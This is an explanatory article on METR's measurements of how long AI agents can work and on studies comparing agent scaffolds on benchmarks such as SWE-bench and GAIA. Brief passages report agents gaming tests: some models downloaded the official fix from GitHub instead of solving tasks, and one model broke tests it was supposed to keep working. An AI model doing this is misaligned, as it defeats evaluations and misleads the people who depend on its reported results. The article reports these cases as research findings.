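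Witkin quotes further differences that METR listed in its paper. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing". The last difference matters for the skeptical argument because an agent has plenty of chances to recover if its mistakes in a test rarely cause permanent damage, and it may not have those chances in a real job.

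In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, which can pass software that a programmer would reject.

Time horizons also vary between fields. METR looked at other domains, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an AI system's time horizon is only meaningful for a particular collection of tasks.

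Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* report, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

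The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. If that explains the gap, models could learn to complete longer software tasks without improving as much at work that needs judgment.

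Another METR experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a task that a program can score but that has no set endpoint. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs.

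GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. METR estimated that a human contributor needs about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup, though it called this estimate very uncertain.

METR used these costs to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI model achieve the same improvement for the same money. The model achieves more than people only below that budget. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best model could compete with people on a few days' worth of progress before falling behind. These gains are small, but skilled people had already worked on the problem 78 times, which made it a much harder test than fixing a typical bug.

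### How long are the tasks inside AI companies?

Naam, a technology writer, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly exaggerates what agents can do in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for AI on tasks of different lengths in its own research, and in November it published a longer, more detailed series. Google published a similar chart for one period.

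Naam estimates that AI models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He found that projections of METR's 80% horizon for current models were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

Those multiples imply projected horizons of about six and nine hours, which nobody had measured. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using the rule of thumb that five extra points double the 80% horizon. The gap would be 27 times for Google and 15 times for OpenAI if measured against the 4 hours he gives for Mythos Preview, although this compares different models.

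Much of the remaining gap may come from who does the task. Naam says that a specialist can often finish one of METR's tasks much faster than the generally skilled programmers who set its official length, up to ten times faster by METR's estimate. If the companies' figures reflect how fast their own specialists work, 4 hours on METR's scale could be as little as 24 minutes on theirs, which is not far from 16. But tenfold is the top of the range, and the Google figure would still be less than half of what METR's scale implies.

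Naam's argument about growth is better because it doesn't depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, benchmark gains are carrying over only partly to ordinary research. But a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

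Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. His case therefore depends more on the slower growth than on the size of the gap.

People can also benefit a lot from agents that they wouldn't leave unsupervised for long. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express describes METR's 11-week study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's internal capability index (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Much of it came from people using models as research assistants while remaining in control.

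Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These self-reports are weak evidence, and one might expect a company whose staff had become 12 times as productive to speed up by more than a factor of two. Outsiders also can't easily assess the evidence behind METR's conclusion because, as Naam complains, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling parts. Still, Anthropic's experience doesn't fit well with the idea that a system must handle long tasks alone before it can do much.

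### Are reliable tasks still short?

For self-contained software tasks with clear tests, the premise is out of date. The length of tasks the best agents can complete has grown from minutes to many hours at 50% reliability, and to several hours at 80%. The uncertainty about the latest models is enormous, but it is mostly about how much longer than half a working day their tasks can be.

The premise is much stronger for work that requires near-perfect reliability, knowledge of a particular workplace or judgment that no test can replace. Nobody has a good estimate of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time. Naam's figures suggest that even at 80% reliability, the limit for real research work may still be tasks of a few minutes, which is a good reason to check an agent's work often.

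A system that completes a day-long programming task half the time is producing a result that almost no random program, and few untrained people, would achieve. Its failures therefore don't show that agents optimize weakly. METR measures the model and the scaffold together, so we can't tell from its time horizons how much of that ability comes from the scaffold. Separating the two requires keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

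## How much does changing the scaffold change the result?

In 2026 several groups ran the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. The differences they found range from almost nothing to 28 percentage points.

Nearly all of these studies compared one agent loop with another, so they provide very little evidence about what a loop adds to a bare model.

### Do commercial products beat simpler scaffolds?

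METR measures most of its time horizons with two scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. For each action, Triframe uses one model call to generate strategic advice, several to propose actions in parallel, and more to compare the proposals, then carries out only the highest-rated one. Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose makers have put far more work into them.

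In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. To check whether any difference was more than luck, it used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, about what you'd expect if the two scaffolds performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

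The products may not have done better because people mostly use them interactively and can catch their mistakes, while METR's tasks involve no human input. In the records of the runs, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realized at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

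METR also checked whether the products needed more tokens by raising the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. METR still thought that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the products moderately. Time horizon measurements are also noisy, so METR could have missed a modest advantage.

Only the Opus comparison tests a minimal loop against a more elaborate scaffold. In the GPT-5 comparison, Codex is a fairly simple loop and Triframe is the elaborate scaffold, so the result, if anything, slightly favors the more elaborate scaffold.

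Later experiments with other scaffolds found similar results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* compared a minimal loop with Codex and two other scaffolds, using four models and 58 chains of programming requests. No scaffold raised any model's success rate on the first attempt, and between 67% and 90% of chains had the same outcome as in the minimal loop. In the bigger scaffolds, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, more often broke tests that it was supposed to keep working. It did so in 36% to 62% of chains, compared with 26% in the minimal loop.

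Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. But they ran each combination only once, so running the same scaffold twice might also have produced an 8-point difference.

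### Would a rerun change just as much?

An agent's score varies from run to run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran an unchanged agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and saw its score vary by as much as 6 points. If a company switches scaffolds and gains 3 points, the gain may be due to chance.

Liu and Han therefore used reruns of the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks as a control. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source product) and mini-SWE-agent, the minimal loop from the makers of SWE-bench. They divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest tasks, which human annotators expected to take more than an hour, and 447 others. They also cut off the agents' internet access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

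On the 45 hard tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or fail to pass. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

Four of the models also tried the larger set. These are the percentages of tasks they solved, with a second number where Liu and Han did a rerun:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 tasks) | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
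| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Averaged over the four models, the two scaffolds' success rates differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). This is the best evidence so far that an elaborate scaffold adds little to a minimal loop on this kind of work.

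The DeepSeek row shows that a single run can misleadingly suggest a scaffold effect. In the first run, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Some of the effects were probably real. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When the model hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, though, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, so a developer who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

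With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and with 445 they can't reliably detect one below about 5 points for a single model. They also tested spreadsheet editing and data analysis, but with only one model. In spreadsheet editing, no two scaffolds differed by more than 2 points. In data analysis, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

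### Thirty-seven issues the best scaffold missed

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaffolds hold models back. It compares five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues. The best agent solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one agent and only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model was able to solve the 37 issues that only other agents solved, and that the best scaffold failed to bring out that ability.

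Rerunning the same agent could produce much of that gap. Suppose an agent always solves 100 of the 300 issues, has an even chance on another 80, and never solves the rest. It solves about 140 in a typical run. Over five runs with the same scaffold, the best run will solve about 145, but the five together will solve about 178 (100 plus 31/32 of the 80), or 33 more. These numbers are plausible because a rerun of such an agent would change about 40 of the 300 outcomes, or 13%, which was Liu and Han's typical figure.

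Luck can't easily explain the other agents' results. The other four solved between 102 and 119 issues, and the best of all the agents solved 45 more than the worst, a gap of 15 percentage points. Rerunning the same agent normally changes its score by much less. At least for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, some scaffolds for fixing software were clearly better than others.

Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold reliably solves certain tasks that another doesn't, as Hao and colleagues' argument suggests. Using the Qwen models, they looked at tasks where, in each of two runs, one scaffold succeeded and the other failed. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five tasks, and the successful scaffold changed on seven. This is about what chance would produce, though 12 tasks is a tiny sample.

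### Two opposite answers about variance

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the scaffold contributes to an agent's success. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight fields, including simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution. They also tested each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict success. Of the variation in success that the statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

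Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for 18 models on several benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark and price per run, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

Both can be right, because the scaffold's share of the variance also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose two models average 40% and 80% across two scaffolds, and one scaffold scores 5 points higher than the other with either model. The scaffold then accounts for 1.5% of the variance between the four averages. If the weaker model averaged 76% instead, the same 5-point difference would account for 61%.

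Ríos-García and colleagues chose models of very unequal strength: GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Their two scaffolds, ReAct and a loop in which the model calls tools through a structured format, were both close to minimal. This choice of models and scaffolds was bound to make the scaffold look unimportant. The 1.5% figure is good evidence that the format of a minimal loop hardly matters, but weak evidence about the effect of planners, critics or search.

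In another part of the same study, the researchers put steps from an earlier successful run into an agent's history before it started. In routine workflows, one or two good steps raised success rates. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received a nearly complete solution. In 68% of runs, agents also ignored evidence they had gathered. So even when a scaffold gives a model a test result, it can't easily make the model draw the right conclusion.

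Gundlach and colleagues compared alternative scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. They point out that the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Most of the alternatives were built for a single benchmark and may not work as well on anything else. Switching to one of them made every model cheaper to run and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, but on GAIA it helped some models and hurt others.

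*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares more models and scaffolds than Ríos-García and colleagues did. Liu and Han report that its scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the difference between scaffolds may be mostly noise, though the larger difference between models is harder to attribute to noise.

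### Where the scaffold made a large difference

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found the largest effects in a controlled comparison. He tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, three times each, and published his predictions beforehand. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, a planner broke up the task, an actor carried it out with tools, and a rater decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out in a fresh context.

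These are the percentages of correct answers on the 86 harder (Level 2) questions, counting runs that crashed as wrong:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

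Starace's figure of 28 points is for Opus, and it leaves out runs that hit a software error, which ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner, actor and rater and none of its runs with ReAct. The gap is 14 points, as in the table, if all 43 would have failed anyway, and 28 if they would have succeeded as often as the others. The error tended to appear after the software had dropped old web addresses from a long history, so it probably hit harder questions more often, and the true gap is probably between the two. Going from 56% to 70% adds about 0.3 bits of optimization power, and going from 56% to 84% adds about 0.6.

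Part of the gap may come from the tools, because the ReAct agents had to operate a web browser while the other agents had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that only the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, give a clean comparison. The differences between those two are still large for some models. Haiku scored 20 points higher with the rater than with the simple plan, and Gemini scored 11 points lower. This fits Liu and Han's finding that the better scaffold depends on the model.

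Starace also switched off reasoning mode for every model to limit costs. A model that can't think at length before acting has more to gain from a scaffold that makes it plan. Liu and Han have a little evidence for this. When they turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two larger scaffolds. With only 45 tasks, this could be partly luck. If it isn't, Starace's results overstate how much the same scaffolds would add to these models in normal use.

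Companies may also train a model to work well in their own scaffold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, gave agents long jobs such as building a board game in stages, and scored how many of the requirements they met. They tried six models in their own scaffold and in development kits from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | AgencyBench scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
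| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's kit, but a gain that large is probably not typical. Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had tuned the model and the kit to each other. Their comparison covers only ten scenarios, and they report no reruns. METR tested the same model in Claude Code and found no advantage over a ReAct loop. Liu and Han tested whether the newer Opus 5.5 does better in Anthropic's own scaffold and found no gain on the hard tasks and about 2 points on the rest.

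Changing the scaffold can greatly change the result when the model's context window fills up. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited an agent to a context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. One version of the scaffold kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the first version and 72 with the second.

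Few people would run a current agent in such a small context window. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent could not shorten its history, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts ran out of context. Most of those attempts were on tasks the model also failed in the other two scaffolds. Managing the context therefore seems to matter most when the limit cuts off work the model could otherwise have finished.

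### Bad connections and large bills

Some large scaffold effects come from how the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a comparison by Zheng and colleagues (2026) in which five scaffolds using the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. This 54-point difference is larger than any effect of scaffold design in the experiments above.

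METR found a small version of this problem. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore those runs. Hao and colleagues found that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting them, so the test evaluated an empty patch. A check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%. Repairs like these would help a user with a badly connected agent a lot, but they only save good work that the scaffold would have thrown away.

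Cost varies far more than accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues found that in some cases a specialized scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold per year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress. Vats and Golev found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task and linked it to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command.

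Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, but the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

A minimal loop doesn't always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least text at the start, but its median run took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Each step resends the whole history, so the smallest scaffold used the most tokens.

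Whether these savings count as optimization power depends on the budget. With unlimited money, a cheaper scaffold that solves the same tasks adds nothing. On a fixed budget, a scaffold that costs a hundredth as much allows a hundred attempts instead of one, which is worth up to 6.6 bits with a perfect verifier. Skeptics who say scaffolds add little usually mean accuracy, and their claim is much weaker for cost.

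### What made task horizons longer?

The longest tasks that agents complete half the time have grown from four minutes with GPT-4 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings. If better scaffolds had caused most of this growth, METR's scaffolds should have changed a lot.

METR's scaffolds didn't change very much. Before moving to new software, METR mainly used Triframe and Modular, a scaffold very similar to ReAct. It now mainly uses Triframe and ReAct. METR built Triframe as a new scaffold for o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, and its early results suggest that Triframe suits GPT-5 better than ReAct does. But even if a better scaffold had doubled the time horizon, that would explain only one of the seven and a half doublings.

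Newer versions of a scaffold also scored about the same as older ones in two studies. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in two releases of Claude Code a year apart, and the number of hard tasks it solved differed by at most one. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with the same model. The later releases did not score significantly higher, but they used nearly twice as many tokens.

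So most of the growth came from the models. The loop was necessary, since no model could complete METR's tasks without a way to run commands. But it was there throughout the series, so it can't explain the change, while a better model can get much more out of the same loop.

Suppose a weak model solves 4% of tasks in a single answer and 5% in a loop, while a strong model solves 10% and 80%. The loop adds one percentage point for the weak model and 70 for the strong one. Switching to the strong model adds six points without the loop and 75 with it. Most of the gain from 4% to 80% requires both the strong model and the loop, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. AutoGPT's failure to improve on GPT-4 and the success of bare loops with recent models fit this pattern.

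### Training inside the loop

Developers now build planning and error handling into models by training them in the same kind of loop that people use them in. Guo and colleagues call this internalization.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. Suppose a model tries to fix the ValueError eight times, with a command shell, and the project's tests pass after two of the attempts. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, for an average of 0.25. A common approach compares each attempt with this average, so the two successes score +0.75 and the six failures score −0.25. It then changes the weights in the direction given by

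the sum over attempts of (R − R̄) × the sum over steps of ∇ log π(a | h)

R is an attempt's reward, R̄ is the average reward, a is what the model wrote at a step, h is the context before it, and π(a | h) is the probability that the model writes a after h. ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

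The computer wrote the error reports, so they are part of h, and training doesn't teach the model to produce them. It does teach the model what to do after reading one. If the model ran main.py before editing it in both successful attempts but guessed in most of the failed ones, it becomes more likely to run the program first. Nobody has to tell it to do this in a prompt or build a planner that enforces it. After many thousands of tasks, the model may also learn to abandon a plan that isn't working, or to run the tests again after a repair.

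This would explain why elaborate scaffolds now add so little on software tasks. An earlier experiment suggests they used to add more. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), cited by Starace, report that the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% or 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on how much effort had gone into getting good results from it. With Opus 5.5, Liu and Han's three scaffolds scored within about 2 points of each other on most of that benchmark. The comparison is rough, since a model that already solves 93% of the tasks has little room to improve.

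Liu and Han have more direct evidence that strong models don't depend on particular tools. They removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command shell in another. In both tests, Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks.

Starace's results are the main evidence against this account. He had predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier GAIA questions once he left out the runs with the software error: the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Perhaps the models had learned in training to do the planning that easy questions need, but not the planning that hard ones need. The experiment can't settle the question, though, because reasoning mode was off and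 the tools were unequal.

Training a model in one scaffold can also make it depend on that scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), whom Liu and Han cite, studied models that other developers had fine-tuned on records of runs from a single scaffold. These models lost as much as 29 points when they moved to a different scaffold, while the original models varied far less. A large difference between scaffolds may therefore only mean that the model is unfamiliar with one of them.

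Gundlach and colleagues suspect that large companies benefit from this dependence. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, which outside developers can't easily copy. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the study's benchmarks, but Gundlach and colleagues stress that they can't tell from their data whether this has happened. In Liu and Han's test, DeepSeek's model got no such advantage from DeepSeek's own scaffold. It solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks with that scaffold, within the range of its results with the other three.

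Changing the scaffold may make little difference because models have already learned the habits a scaffold would supply. If so, they learned those habits by acting in a loop and seeing what happened, so the loop has contributed more than any test of finished models can measure.

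## When does a scaffold add a great deal?

An elaborate scaffold adds little to a minimal loop on ordinary software repairs, but on some other tasks, changing the scaffold can take the same model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. This tends to happen when the scaffold supplies something the model lacks during a single run: a way to check many attempts, a fresh start at each step, or a memory of what it has already worked out.

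### Many attempts and a verifier

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success 87% of the time. But the system needs a verifier to find it, since picking one of the 100 at random still succeeds only 2% of the time.

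Independence matters just as much, because more attempts don't help with tasks that a model always fails. However, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites a study by Brown and colleagues, who found that generating more candidates raises the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, builds new attempts on the best earlier ones, whereas repeated sampling starts each attempt from scratch. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate program. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can also keep separate populations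 of programs, called islands, so that the search doesn't settle on one early idea.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many connections as possible but no triangles and no loops of length four. An ordinary search would add or remove one connection at a time. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best network so far, and its score is that of the best network it finds. One slow and expensive model call can therefore start a cheap search through millions of networks.

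The researchers, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but fell short on others. It did best when a score could rise gradually towards a solution. It was good at finding new combinations of standard ideas, and the researchers don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

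The model inside the loop still matters. On one fairly simple problem, running a small model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. It needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does benefit from better models. A better model can apparently replace much of the search, but the evaluator is still necessary.

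People supply some of the optimization power too. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. It did much better after the researchers told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one. The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when its users were experts on the problem.

Writing a verifier can take a lot of work, even when running it takes little compute. One group needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

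AlphaEvolve's results don't depend on one company's code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat two other open systems on six of nine problems, though nine problems are too few to say much about which design is better. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists uses of the method outside mathematics, such as data center scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication, all of which a program can score.

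### Two systems compared with their own models

Google's AI co-mathematician divides a problem among agents that work in parallel, write and run code, search the literature and review each other's reports. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that it solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that runs many of its agents, scored 19%. Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers, so the developers never saw them. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and missed two that at least one earlier system had.

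Some of the 29-point gain may come from extra computation or from Deep Think, a separate Google reasoning system that the co-mathematician could call, rather than from the scaffold. Epoch normally limits how many tokens a model can use, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours.

An example from another test shows how the scaffold itself can help. Given a question about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician converted the core of the problem into a logical formula and solved it with existing software. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, working alone, tried to solve the problem by pure theory, which was much harder. They could also run code, but their setup made it difficult to develop and test anything complex.

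ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a system that makes up to 29 attempts with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts work from text, some from pictures, and some write a program to transform the grid. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each names its two favorites. On the hidden test set, the results were as follows:

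| System | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (High) | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

In Land's analysis of the public test set, at least one attempt was correct for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. Using judges instead of choosing the most common answers added seven, and a judge solved one more by combining parts of several wrong attempts. A simple vote would therefore have solved about 120, or 72%. So most of the improvement probably came from making many different attempts, and only a little from the judges.

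The judges could still pick a correct answer that a vote would miss. On one puzzle, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong grid and eight agreed on another. The judges found that the attempts disagreed only about what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. One of those guesses matched the only correct attempt.

Land found that adding structure, by prescribing a way to reason or having models refine their answers repeatedly, made the attempts more alike and lowered performance.

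### A million moves without an error

A small error rate per step is enough to ruin a very long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided this by voting on every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Leading models given the whole puzzle had failed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

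Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call received the strategy, the current arrangement and the previous move, and had to return only the next move and the new arrangement. The scaffold repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This is true of every such sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

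1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

To get through a task of s steps, the system has to win s of these votes, so this probability is raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of making no mistake at all:

| Error rate per answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | About 0 | About 0 | 34% | 98.9% |

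When the error rate is 1%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers chose a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

This would work poorly if each call covered more moves, because complete answers would seldom match. At a 1% error rate, the formula implies that calls covering 1,000 moves each would make the whole task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

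Voting barely improved the running-sum models described earlier. A likely reason is that their context still contained their old mistakes, while each call in the Hanoi system started with a clean, very short context.

The method also requires errors to be only weakly correlated. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. The scaffold discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, since these often meant that the model had become confused. This noticeably reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

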